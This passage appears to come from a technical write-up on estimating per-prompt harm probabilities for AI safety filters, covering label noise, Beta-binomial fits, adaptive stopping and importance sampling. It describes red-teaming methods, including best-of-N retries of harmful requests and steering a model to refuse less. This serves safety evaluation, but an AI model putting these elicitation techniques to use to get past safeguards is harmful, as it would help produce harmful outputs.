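| Low-risk | 9,000 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 | 9 |
| Middle-risk | 800 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 | 760 |
| High-risk | 200 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 80 |

Only 8.5% of the labels are wrong, but nearly 90% of the errors fall on the middle-risk prompts, where wrong labels are 19 times as common as right ones. The same overall error rate would be a mild problem if the noise rate were the same for every prompt.

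Experimental evidence suggests that the pattern of label noise can matter as much as the amount. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) built 90 test settings by degrading images and tables in known ways and having a pool of classifiers label the results. Two popular methods for noisy labels, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed in some of these settings, although they had worked with a similar amount of noise from unreliable labelers.

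Most of the errors are missed 1s, so a builder might try a class-dependent correction. The result depends on which prompts the builder uses to estimate ρ₁, because ρ₁ varies among prompts above the limit. The middle-risk and high-risk prompts are all "perfect examples", because their wanted label is certainly 1, but the two groups give very different estimates. The table shows the threshold that each estimate leads to, with ρ₀ = 0.001 (author's calculations).

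| Prompts used to estimate ρ₁ | Estimate of ρ₁ | Corrected threshold | Middle-risk prompts (p = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 0.40 | 0.30 | Allowed |
| All 1,000 above the limit | 0.84 | 0.08 | Allowed |
| Middle-risk | 0.95 | 0.026 | Blocked |

A method that looks for the most consistent labels would tend to choose the high-risk prompts and get the worst of these thresholds. Even using the correct average rate, 0.84, puts all 800 middle-risk prompts on the wrong side of the threshold.

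### When the best classifier survives the noise

The classifier with the fewest expected errors on a set of labels predicts the more likely label for each input, so its threshold is a probability of 1/2. Menon and colleagues prove that instance-dependent noise leaves this classifier unchanged if every flip rate is below 1/2. The flip rates can otherwise vary in any way from one input to the next, and the builder doesn't need to know them.

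The formula for o(x) shows why. If the flip rate ρ(x) is below 1/2, the noise pulls the probability of a recorded 1 towards 1/2 but never past it, so the more likely label stays more likely. The noise does slow learning. A classifier's excess error (its error rate minus that of the best classifier) can be up to 1/(1 − 2ρ) times as large on the wanted labels as on the recorded ones, where ρ is the highest flip rate. If the highest flip rate is 0.4, that factor is 5.

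Menon and colleagues also ran experiments on images of handwritten digits, flipping training labels more often for digits that were hard to tell apart. With 30% of the labels flipped, a linear classifier still told sixes from sevens with 94.5% accuracy on clean test labels. Isotron, which estimates the probability of a recorded label of 1 from a linear score, reached 95.7%. With 39% flipped, the linear classifier's accuracy fell to 82.6% and Isotron's to 87.7%.

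The single-draw labels fail the condition. The low-risk and high-risk prompts have flip rates of 0.001 and 0.4, both below 1/2, but the middle-risk prompts have a flip rate of 0.95. The recorded label for a middle-risk prompt is therefore usually 0, which is wrong, and more data would only make the classifier more confident in that label.

A second result from the same paper matters if the target is p(x) and the labels contain some additional noise. For any threshold t,

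w(x) > t exactly when o(x) > t + ρ(x)·(1 − 2t)

At t = 1/2 the last term disappears, so the usual threshold still works. At any other threshold, the correct cutoff depends on each input's flip rate. For a harm limit of 0.02, the cutoff moves to about 0.03 if the additional flip rate is 0.01, and to 0.068 if it is 0.05. A builder who ignored a flip rate of 0.05 and kept the cutoff at 0.02 would block all 10,000 prompts, because even the low-risk ones would have a recorded 1 about 5.1% of the time (author's calculations). A perfect judge adds no noise, so ρ(x) is 0 and the cutoff stays at τ.

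### Prompts that carry no signal

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure how much the recorded label reveals about the wanted one at each input. They call this the relative signal strength. With two classes it is

(o(x) − 1/2) / (w(x) − 1/2), or 0 if that is negative

The numerator is the signed distance of the recorded label's probability from 1/2, and the denominator is the same distance for the wanted label. When the two probabilities lie on opposite sides of 1/2, the ratio is negative, the more likely recorded label is the wrong one, and the signal strength is 0.

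Applying this to single-draw labels takes two substitutions. The probability of a recorded 1 is simply p(x), and w(x) is 1 for prompts above the harm limit and 0 for the others. For a harm limit below 1/2, the signal strength is therefore

- 1 − 2p(x) for prompts at or below the limit
- 2p(x) − 1 for prompts above the limit, or 0 if that is negative

This gives 0.998 for the low-risk prompts, 0.2 for the high-risk ones and 0 for the middle-risk ones. More generally, the signal strength is zero for every prompt whose harm probability lies between τ and 1/2 (author's derivation). A stricter limit widens this range, which disappears only if the operator tolerates harm in half of all responses.

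Zhu and colleagues prove two bounds on the excess error that remains after training on noisy labels. If a share ε of the inputs has little or no signal, no training method can guarantee an excess error below about ε/2 across all problems of this kind, however many labels it uses. Ordinary training, which ignores the noise, guarantees an excess error of at most about ε. Both bounds also have a term that shrinks as the data grow, though more slowly when the signal is weak. Ignoring the noise is therefore close to the best that any method can guarantee. In the running example ε is 0.08, so the bounds are 4% and 8%. Ordinary training would have an excess error of 8%, since it allows all 800 middle-risk prompts (author's calculation).

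Experiments by Zhu and colleagues show that the overall amount of noise can matter little. In one set of photographs, people had mislabeled 40% of the images. Zhu and colleagues estimate that at most 4% of the images had no signal, and a simple classifier that ignored the noise reached about 96% accuracy. The running example has fewer wrong labels (8.5%) but a larger share of prompts with no signal (8%).

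A builder who tests on single-draw labels may not notice the problem. The table compares three filters on the running example (author's calculations).

| Filter | Agreement with single-draw labels | Harmful responses let through (of 169) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks nothing | 98.3% | 169 |
| Blocks high-risk prompts | 98.7% | 49 |
| Blocks high-risk and middle-risk prompts | 91.5% | 9 |

The filter the operator wants has by far the lowest score. Some theoretical guarantees have the same weakness. Diochnos points out that the guarantee for an important algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues, designed for instance-dependent noise, concerns errors on the noisy labels rather than on the wanted ones.

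### Why the lower bounds do not settle the matter

*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) considers noise that depends on both the input and the wanted label, and assumes only that ρ₁(x) + ρ₀(x) never exceeds some number ρ below 1. It shows that for any method that learns from noisy labels alone, there is a problem on which the method's expected excess error is at least ρ/16, even with unlimited data.

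Single-draw labels fit this model. Each prompt has only one wanted label, so only one of the two flip rates applies and the other can be 0. The highest sum of the two rates in the running example is 0.95, which makes the lower bound about 6%. Im and Grigas also prove an upper bound for ordinary training, but its noise term is 3ρ, or 2.85 here. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound is no use in the example (author's calculations).

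The proof of the lower bound uses two imaginary worlds that produce the same noisy data. When ρ = 0.5, for example, a certain input in the first world has the wanted label 1 two-thirds of the time, and the noise turns a quarter of those 1s into 0s. In the second world, its wanted label is 1 one-third of the time, and the noise turns a quarter of the 0s into 1s. The best prediction is 1 in the first world and 0 in the second. But the recorded label is 1 exactly half the time in both, so the learner can't use the recorded labels to work out which world it is in.

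The argument only works if the learner does not know how the noise behaves. With single-draw labels and a perfect judge, the builder knows that the probability of a recorded 1 is p(x) and that the wanted label is 1 exactly when p(x) is above τ. Two worlds with the same distribution of recorded labels therefore have the same p(x) for every prompt and the same wanted labels, so the pair of worlds in the proof cannot occur. The same reasoning applies to the lower bound of Zhu and colleagues, which they say holds only without additional assumptions.

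Because the noise is known, a builder can train the filter to estimate p(x) and block every prompt whose estimate is above τ. A classifier that cuts at 1/2 cannot separate middle-risk prompts from low-risk ones, but the recorded labels still distinguish them, because a recorded 1 is 50 times as common among middle-risk prompts. Menon and colleagues derived special conditions under which noise preserves the ranking of inputs. Those conditions are not needed here, because the probability of a recorded 1 is p(x) itself, so every prompt above the limit ranks higher than every prompt below it.

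Recent work on instance-dependent noise does not change this conclusion, but it shows how much harder the problem is when the form of the noise is unknown. Each input's flip rates cannot be determined from noisy labels alone, so *MIND* (2026) assumes that they are a mixture of a few patterns shared across inputs. A filter builder would need a similar assumption, or some clean labels, to deal with a judge whose error rates vary from prompt to prompt.

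Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, use clean labels. They combine a large noisy dataset with a small one that experts have checked, and test the method on chest X-rays. The large set provides an estimate of o(x), and the small set provides estimates of the flip rates. An input should get the label 1 if o(x) is at least

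(1 − ρ₁(x) + ρ₀(x)) / 2

This is the earlier class-dependent threshold, but with a separate value for each input. Inputs too close to their threshold go to an expert or get a provisional label that reflects the uncertainty.

The rule gives the right answer for all three groups in the running example. The threshold is 0.025 for middle-risk prompts, whose o(x) is 0.05, and 0.3 for high-risk prompts, whose o(x) is 0.6, so both groups should be blocked. For low-risk prompts the threshold is just over 0.5, far above their o(x) of 0.001, so they should be allowed (author's calculations). A filter builder doesn't need this rule to handle the model's own randomness, since the flip rates follow from p(x) and τ. But the example confirms that the wanted decision can be recovered even with a flip rate of 0.95.

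### What the remedy needs

The filter has to learn p(x), and not just the likelier label. Whether it does depends partly on the loss. Take the squared loss, which is the square of the difference between the score and the label. If a prompt's harm probability is p and the filter gives it a score of s, the expected loss is

p·(1 − s)² + (1 − p)·s²

This is smallest when s = p. Patrini and colleagues note that cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, has the same property. A loss that only counts wrong predictions does not, because for a middle-risk prompt that loss is smallest when the filter always predicts 0. Some methods for noisy labels share this flaw. They treat a label that contradicts its neighbours as a mistake, so they would discard or down-weight the 40 recorded 1s among the middle-risk prompts.

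Another option is to weight the errors when counting them. Natarajan and colleagues use a result by Scott, who showed that if missed harm has a weight of 1 − α and false alarms a weight of α, the best classifier blocks prompts whose probability of harm exceeds α. For a harm limit of 0.02, a missed harmful response should therefore count 49 times as much as a false alarm. In the running example, allowing the middle-risk prompts would then give a weighted error of 40 × 49 = 1,960, compared with 760 for blocking them. For the low-risk prompts, the weighted error is 441 for allowing and 8,991 for blocking (author's calculations). The filter therefore blocks the middle-risk prompts and allows the low-risk ones, as the operator wants, using the same single-draw labels. However, changing the harm limit requires retraining this filter, whereas a filter that estimates p(x) needs only a new cutoff.

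Both methods need enough data, because a single label gives almost no information about its prompt's harm probability and the filter has to pool labels from similar prompts. If it can recognize all 800 middle-risk prompts as similar, the share of harmful responses among them will be between about 3.5% and 6.5% in 95% of repetitions, which is above the limit. With only 100 similar prompts, there is a 12% chance that at most two give a harmful response, in which case the estimate would not exceed the limit (author's calculations). Real prompts don't fall into three distinct groups, so the number similar enough to pool may be much smaller than the size of the dataset would suggest.

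The model must also be flexible enough to distinguish the groups. Menon and colleagues assume a classifier that can represent any pattern, and warn that their main result may fail for a more limited one. If a filter could not distinguish middle-risk from low-risk prompts, it would give all 9,800 of them a score of about 0.005 and allow them (author's calculation). But a very flexible model can memorize the individual labels, which pushes its scores towards 0 and 1. When Zhu and colleagues trained a whole image network on noisy labels, its accuracy fell as noise increased. Accuracy fell much less when they trained only a simple classifier on features from an existing network.

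Finally, the scores must be calibrated, meaning that prompts with a score of 0.05 give a harmful response about 5% of the time. Good ranking is not enough, because a filter whose scores were all a third of the true harm probability would rank the prompts perfectly but give the middle-risk ones a score of about 0.017, which is below the limit τ. For the blocking decision, calibration matters mainly near τ. A high-risk prompt is blocked whether it scores 0.4 or 0.8, but an error of 0.03 can change whether a middle-risk prompt is blocked.

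## Estimating a prompt's harm probability from a few responses

A builder who can sample several responses per prompt can estimate p(x) for each prompt separately, instead of relying on the filter to pool similar prompts. In the running example, ten responses per prompt are enough to identify nearly all the high-risk prompts, but distinguishing middle-risk from low-risk prompts takes far more.

### Drawing and counting responses

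The builder sets the model version, system prompt and sampling settings to the values the deployed system will use. The builder then draws k responses to the prompt in separate calls, each with a new seed, and has the judge classify each response. If the judge classifies h of the k responses as harmful, the builder estimates p(x) as h/k and reports it with an interval.

Evaluators also have to define "harmful" in advance, because the definition can change the result more than the sampling does. Broadwater drew 100 responses to each of 90 prompts at temperature 0. Gemma 3N E4B gave harmful responses 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS 20B 1.3%, a ratio of about 4. When responses that didn't clearly refuse a harmful request also counted as harmful, the rates were 19.5% and 1.7%, a ratio of about 11.

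Broadwater found that estimates stabilized after about 20 to 50 responses per prompt. That many responses is reasonable for measuring failure rates of several percent, but too few to show that a prompt's harm probability is below a limit of 0.02.

### What the interval means

If the responses are independent, h follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in k tosses of a weighted coin. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard choice for this case, to the harm probability of a single prompt. The lower end of the 95% interval is the value of p at which h or more harmful responses would have a 2.5% chance. The upper end is the value at which h or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. Intervals built this way contain the true p at least 95% of the time.

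Confidence intervals for a prompt's harm probability are wide when only a few responses are sampled. One harmful response out of 10 gives an interval from 0.3% to 44.5%, which is compatible with both a middle-risk prompt and a fairly dangerous one. Three out of 25 gives 2.5% to 31%, which is still wide but entirely above the 2% limit (author's calculations).

The commonest result for most prompts is no harmful response at all. The share is then 0, but p may not be. Setting (1 − p)^k, the chance of k harmless responses in a row, to 5% and solving for p gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

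1 − 0.05^(1/k)

For k above about 30, this bound is close to 3/k. The table shows the bound and the number of middle-risk prompts in the running example that would give no harmful response (author's calculations).

| Harmless responses in a row, k | Upper bound on p | Middle-risk prompts with this result (of 800) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 479 |
| 25 | 11.3% | 222 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 62 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5 |
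| 149 | 2.0% | Fewer than 1 |

Ten harmless responses show very little about a prompt's harm probability p, and it takes 149 to put the upper bound on p below the harm limit. With 149 draws per prompt, about 1,250 of the 9,000 low-risk prompts would still give at least one harmful response by chance and need further draws (author's calculation). A prompt with p above the bound would have given at least one harmful response more than 95% of the time in the same number of draws. This does not mean that p has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

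Drawing 149 responses to all 10,000 prompts may be affordable. In Broadwater's cost illustration, 50 responses to each of 225 prompts cost about $0.95, including the judge. At that price, 1.49 million responses would cost about $126 (author's calculation), though large models and long responses cost much more. Cost becomes an obstacle when harm is rarer, as it was for many queries in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Importance sampling is better suited to those cases. It makes harmful responses more frequent, then corrects the estimate for this.

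### Borrowing strength from other prompts

The binomial interval for a prompt uses only that prompt's responses. But if most prompts in a set are nearly harmless, a prompt with 0 harmful responses out of 10 is probably nearly harmless too. A builder can estimate how harm probabilities are distributed across the whole set and then combine that distribution with each prompt's count of harmful responses.

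The usual choice is a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. The density at p is proportional to

p^(a − 1) · (1 − p)^(b − 1)

and the mean is a/(a + b). When a is below 1 and b above 1, most of the probability lies near 0, with a long tail of riskier prompts.

To fit a and b, the builder needs the probability of each count. If a prompt's p comes from the Beta distribution and its responses are independent, the probability of h harmful responses out of k is

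C(k, h) · B(a + h, b + k − h) / B(a, b)

C(k, h) is the number of ways to choose h of the k responses, and B is the Beta function, the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. This formula is the Beta-binomial distribution. Maximum likelihood chooses the a and b that make the observed counts most probable. An optimizer does this by maximizing the sum of the log probabilities over all prompts. k can differ between prompts.

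Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* why the fit should use the counts and not the shares. A share of 0 out of 10 is only a rough estimate of p, but fitting a curve to the shares treats it as exact. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) used the Beta-binomial fit earlier, in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They show that an older method, which sorts the shares into bins, puts too many prompts near 0.

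After the fit, updating a prompt only takes addition. A prompt with h harmful responses out of k has the distribution Beta(a + h, b + k − h), with mean

(a + h) / (a + b + k)

Feng and colleagues test their fitting method on simulated data with a = 0.4 and b = 4. With these values, the estimate for every prompt before any responses is 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%. The table shows how the estimate changes after 10 responses (author's calculations).

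| Harmful responses out of 10 | Share | Updated estimate of p | Chance that p is above 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.8% | 38% |
| 1 | 10% | 9.7% | 89% |
| 3 | 30% | 23.6% | Over 99.9% |

The updated estimate is a weighted average of the prompt's own share and the mean of the set. The Beta distribution counts as a + b = 4.4 extra responses, so after 10 real ones the prompt's own share has 69% of the weight, and after 100 it has 96%.

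In the first row, the estimate of 2.8% is above the harm limit, yet p is more likely than not to be below it. The estimate is a mean, and a few risky prompts pull it up. The mean is the right number for predicting how many harmful responses to expect, but the chance in the last column is better suited to deciding whether the prompt exceeds the limit.

Borrowing strength also reduces the number of responses needed. With this Beta distribution, 79 harmless responses in a row are enough to reduce the probability that p exceeds 0.02 to less than 5%, compared with 149 under the binomial bound (author's calculation). This reduction comes entirely from the assumed distribution, so it is only as reliable as that distribution's fit.

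The fit does not need many responses per prompt. In the 159-prompt simulation, Feng and colleagues found that 10 responses per prompt gave much better estimates of a and b than 5, and that 50 did almost as well as 1,000. With 10,000 responses in total, the estimate of a was most precise at about 10 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. That split is best for learning about the set as a whole, but it may not be best for training a filter.

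### Predicting many attempts from few

The fitted distribution also predicts what happens when users keep trying. The chance that a prompt drawn from the set gives at least one harmful response in N attempts is

1 − B(a, b + N) / B(a, b)

For large N, Feng and colleagues simplify this to

1 − (Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)) · N^(−a)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With Beta(0.4, 4), the exact formula gives 9% for one attempt, 41% for 10, 74% for 100 and 89% for 1,000 (author's calculations). This growth is one reason to set a stricter limit where users can retry freely.

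A larger exponent a means that the share of prompts that have produced harm at least once grows faster as attempts increase. When a is 0.4, about 40% of the prompts that have produced no harm so far will still have produced none after ten times as many attempts (author's calculation). Feng and colleagues write in one passage that a larger a means slower growth, but their formula implies faster growth.

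The test covered 159 harmful requests from HarmBench in 12 settings, which combined two models, two judges and three automated ways of varying the requests. Each request was tried 10,000 times in each setting to establish the true rates. The method then used only 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000. The 12 prediction errors in the results table average 1.66 percentage points, although the introduction gives 1.25. A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)^N, was off by 12.04 points. Its weakness is that it predicts zero risk for any request with no success in 100 attempts, however many attempts follow.

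The version that achieved 1.66 points takes only the parameter *a* from the fit and extrapolates from the success rate observed at 100 attempts, which makes it less sensitive to a poor fit. Its remaining errors were mostly underestimates, the largest being 6 points.

These results do not carry over directly to a prompt filter. Each attempt in the study samples a new wording of the prompt as well as a new response, and the model also allows for variation in the judge's verdict. The estimate is therefore the harm probability of a request averaged over many wordings, whereas p(x) is the harm probability of one fixed prompt. The formulas hold for both, but harm probabilities for fixed prompts may be distributed differently, and a Beta curve may fit them less well.

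### When the Beta assumption misleads

Feng and colleagues checked how well the Beta distribution fit their data, and it passed in 9 of the 12 settings. The other three, including the setting with the 6-point error, had borderline results or too many requests with success rates near 0 or 1, which suggests two separate clusters. Passing is fairly weak evidence of a good fit, because 159 requests may be too few to reveal a moderate misfit.

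A common problem is that some prompts may have a harm probability of exactly zero, for example because a fixed rule always blocks the answer. A Beta distribution gives every prompt some chance of harm, so it predicts that every prompt will eventually produce a harmful response. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a parameter for the share of prompts at zero. If that share is 30%, the predicted share of prompts that eventually produce harm levels off at 70% instead of approaching 100%. With few responses per prompt, though, the counts barely distinguish a probability of zero from a probability of 0.0001.

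The running example has a different problem, because its prompts form three groups and a Beta distribution is one smooth curve. Fitting a Beta-binomial distribution to the counts expected from 10 responses per prompt gives roughly Beta(0.027, 1.57). Its mean of 1.7% is correct, but many of the estimates for individual prompts are poor. The table compares them with estimates made knowing the three groups and their sizes (author's calculations).

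| Harmful responses out of 10 | Estimate from the fitted Beta | Estimate from the true groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24% | 0.35% |
| 1 | 8.9% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 43% | 60% |

A prompt with 2 harmful responses is almost certainly middle-risk, so its true harm probability is probably 5%. The Beta curve, which has no gap between the middle-risk and high-risk groups, gives an estimate of 17.5%. This error makes no difference at a limit of 2%, since both estimates are above it, but at a limit of 10% it would get the prompt wrongly blocked.

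The fitted distribution also depends on the set of prompts. After 0 harmful responses out of 10, the estimate is 0.24% with the distribution fitted to the running example and 2.8% with Beta(0.4, 4). A builder who fitted the distribution to prompts written by safety testers and then applied it to ordinary traffic could overestimate p about tenfold. Feng and colleagues warn that a and b are specific to a set of prompts and a system, and that changing the prompts or the system may require a new fit.

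Kazdan and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the fit converges to the best available Beta distribution as responses accumulate, but they note that its predictions may still differ from the true rates if a Beta distribution is the wrong choice. A simple check is to compare how many prompts had 0, 1, 2, etc. harmful responses with how many the fitted distribution predicts. If the counts differ, a mixture of several groups may fit better. The individual estimates become less sensitive to the choice of distribution as k grows.

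### Spending draws near the limit

Sampling the same number of responses for every prompt wastes some of the responses. If 6 of a prompt's 10 responses are harmful, its harm probability is clearly above the 0.02 limit, and more responses will not change the decision. Adaptive sampling stops early on such prompts and samples more responses for prompts that could still fall on either side of the limit.

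*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for choosing which prompt to sample next. Each prompt has its own Beta distribution, which gives the chance γ that its harm probability is above the threshold. The uncertainty about how many prompts exceed the threshold is the sum of γ(1 − γ) over all prompts. A prompt contributes most when γ is 0.5 and almost nothing when γ is near 0 or 1. After each response, the program samples the prompt whose next response is expected to reduce the sum most.

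On two benchmarks for AI agents, this rule needed 43–44% fewer responses than equal allocation to estimate the count, and on a comparison of two chatbots it needed less than half as many. To test the rule on safety, Kher and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench to GPT-4o-mini and counted how many the model refused more than 95% of the time. The rule gave little advantage, because most requests were above that threshold and each needed many responses to confirm it. With a threshold of 80% or lower, the rule needed 54–84% fewer responses than equal allocation.

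A harm limit of 0.02 resembles the difficult case because it corresponds to a refusal threshold of 98% if every response that is not a refusal is harmful. The running example shows the same difficulty. Suppose a builder draws 10 responses to every prompt, blocks prompts with at least 2 harmful responses, and brings the total to 149 for each of the rest. The first step blocks nearly all the high-risk prompts and 69 middle-risk ones. However, the plan reduces the 1.49 million responses by only about 2.5% (author's calculation), because most of them are used to confirm that low-risk prompts are low-risk.

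The fitted Beta distribution would allow a much earlier stop. After 10 harmless responses, it gives a chance of about 3% that p is above the limit, so a rule that stops below 5% would clear the prompt. That rule would clear about 8,900 low-risk prompts, but also 479 middle-risk ones (author's calculation). After 50 responses, 62 middle-risk prompts would still have no harmful response. A builder should therefore choose the stopping point based on both the cost and how many missed prompts are acceptable.

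Stopping early also makes the intervals less reliable. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an ordinary confidence interval has its stated reliability only if the number of draws was fixed in advance. A builder who checks after every response and stops when the interval clears the limit has many chances to stop on a misleading result. For example, one harmful response out of one gives a 95% interval that starts at 2.5%, so the builder would block the prompt after a single draw.

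A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each number of draws, that all contain the true value at once with the stated probability, so the builder can stop at any time. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to decide whether a prompt's failure rate is above or below a limit. After n responses, the interval extends on each side of the observed share by

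√( ln(2 · log₂(2n) / δ) / (2n) )

where δ is the accepted chance of error. Drawing stops when the whole interval is on one side of the limit.

This interval is too wide for a low harm limit. With δ = 0.05 and a limit of 0.02, a prompt whose share of harmful responses stayed at 60% would need about 8 responses, but one that never gave a harmful response would need about 7,900 (author's calculations). The interval is equally wide whether the share is 0 or one half, although counts of rare events vary much less. Checking only at one or two numbers of responses chosen in advance, and dividing the accepted error between the checks, is simpler and requires far fewer responses here.

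Bayesian estimates such as those of Kher and colleagues do not need this correction. The rule for choosing the next prompt depends only on past results, so it adds no information about a or b beyond the responses themselves. Kazdan and colleagues show this for their own adaptive method. The estimates still depend on the Beta assumption, however, and do not guarantee a particular error rate for every prompt.

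*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that adaptive selection can make stopping decisions invalid, because its method estimates average performance over a set of items and a sample that favours some items can distort that average. An adaptive builder can still estimate each prompt's p, but should not use the share of harmful responses among all draws as the rate for the whole set, because it gives too much weight to the prompts that received more draws. Averaging the prompts' individual estimates avoids this. The paper also warns about changes in the model during testing, which would affect any of these methods.

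Builders who want a guarantee without assuming a Beta distribution can use a prompt's text to decide how many responses to draw. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) predict a lower bound on how many responses a prompt will give before the first unsafe one. If a prompt gives no unsafe response within its budget of draws, they know only that its first unsafe response would take longer than the budget. The guarantee holds on average over new prompts from the same source, even if responses to the same prompt depend on one another. But the builder must set each prompt's budget before seeing any responses, so they can't move draws to prompts that turn out to be near the limit.

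## Estimating harm that appears once in thousands of responses

Suppose a prompt's harm probability, p, is 0.0001. A builder who draws 1,000 responses will see no harm about 90% of the time and will estimate p as 0. In most of the remaining cases exactly one response is harmful, which gives an estimate of 0.001, ten times too high. It takes about 30,000 harmless responses in a row to bring the 95% upper bound on p down to 0.0001, and about a million draws to get a standard error of 10% of p (author's calculations). A Beta-binomial fit doesn't solve the problem, because with so few harmful responses the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the Beta distribution near zero.

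A builder with a harm limit of 0.02 can ignore prompts that yield harm once in thousands of responses. These prompts matter when the harm is severe enough to need a much lower limit, or when traffic is heavy. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a one-in-a-million behaviour could occur thousands of times daily. Drawing 30,000 responses to each of the 10,000 prompts in the running example would cost about $25,000 at Broadwater's price per response (author's calculation).

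### How many requests lead to rare harm

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured rare harm by repeated sampling. They sent each of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark, 10,000 times to five open models at temperature 1. The requests used no tricks to get around safety training. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

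| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repetition may not explain the whole increase, because the greedy responses were also generated at a lower temperature. False alarms by the judge may also have inflated the figures in the last column.

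A request has a 50% chance of producing at least one harmful response in 10,000 when p is about 0.00007, so the last column is roughly the share of requests with p above that value (author's calculation). Many of those requests probably have a p far below 0.02. When Angell and colleagues drew only 100 responses to each of 100 requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the requests.

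### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling draws responses from a second model that is more prone to harm, then corrects for the difference. The deployed model is the target and the second model is the proposal. The builder

1. draws k responses to the prompt from the proposal;
2. has the judge classify each response, with h = 1 for harmful and h = 0 for harmless;
3. computes the probability of each response under both models, by multiplying its token probabilities, and divides the target's figure by the proposal's to get a weight, w;
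4. averages the products of weight and verdict.

The estimate is

(1/k) · Σ wᵢ·hᵢ

If the proposal produces a response 5,000 times as often as the target does, that response gets a weight of 1/5,000, which corrects for the oversampling. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful response that the target can.

Suppose a prompt has p = 0.0001, and the proposal makes every harmful response 5,000 times as likely, so that half its responses are harmful. Of 500 draws from the proposal, about 250 are harmful, and each of these has a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. These weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of about 0.0001. The standard error is about 4.5% of p. Plain sampling would need about 5 million draws to be as precise (author's calculations).

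### Why a poor proposal gives poor estimates

A real proposal makes some harmful responses much more likely and others hardly more likely. Suppose the target has two kinds of harmful response, each with a probability of 0.00005. If the proposal produces the first kind in half of draws and the second in only one of 10,000, the first kind has a weight of 0.0001 and the second has a weight of 0.5.

In 95% of runs with 500 draws, the second kind never appears and the estimate is about 0.00005, half the true value. In nearly all the other runs it appears once, and the estimate is about 0.00105, more than ten times the true value (author's calculations). Almost every run therefore gives a wrong estimate, although the average over many runs is correct.

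Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts. Divided by p², the variance of the estimate is

(1/k) · [ (1 − r)/r + D/r ]

where r is the share of the proposal's responses that are harmful. D is the chi-square divergence, which measures how differently the two models divide their probability among the harmful responses. It is 0 if the proportions are the same. The table applies the formula to the examples above (author's calculations).

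| Method | r | D | Value in brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.0001 | 0 | 9,999 |
| Proposal that raises all harm equally | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Proposal that neglects the second kind | 0.5 | 1,250 | 2,500 |

Both proposals produce harmful responses half the time, but the first reduces the number of draws needed by a factor of 10,000 and the second by a factor of only 4. If the second proposal gave the second kind of harm a probability of 0.00001, which is lower than its probability under the target, it would need 2.5 times as many draws as plain sampling (author's calculation).

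The builder may not notice the problem, because in the 95% of runs where the second kind never appears, all the harmful responses have the same weight and the estimate looks very stable. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights cannot show whether the proposal covers unseen harmful responses. Long responses also make estimation harder because the token ratios multiply. If the target makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely than the proposal does, the response has a weight of about 13,800 (author's calculation).

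### How well it works on harmful responses

Angell and colleagues make their proposal by adjusting the target's internal activations so that it refuses less often. They then blend in the target's own token probabilities so that the proposal can still produce anything the target can. A stronger adjustment gives more harmful responses, but also makes responses less typical of the target. They therefore use 10% of the requests to find the setting with the lowest variance, then apply that setting to all of them.

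With 1,000 importance-sampling draws per request, most of their estimates were close to those from 10,000 plain draws. They report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer draws than plain sampling, and that 500 draws can be enough to estimate a harm probability of around 0.0001. They also tested 20 ordinary questions for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 20 for made-up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling for every number of draws, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

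The evidence is weakest for the rarest harm, because the reference values come from only 10,000 plain draws. One harmful response in 10,000 gives a 95% interval from 0.0000025 to 0.00056 (author's calculation), so many different estimates would appear to agree with it. The comparison also leaves out requests with no harmful response in the reference sample, so the remaining requests with very rare harm are those whose reference values are too high by chance. Counting draws also leaves out the compute needed to tune the proposal and to calculate each response's probability under two models.

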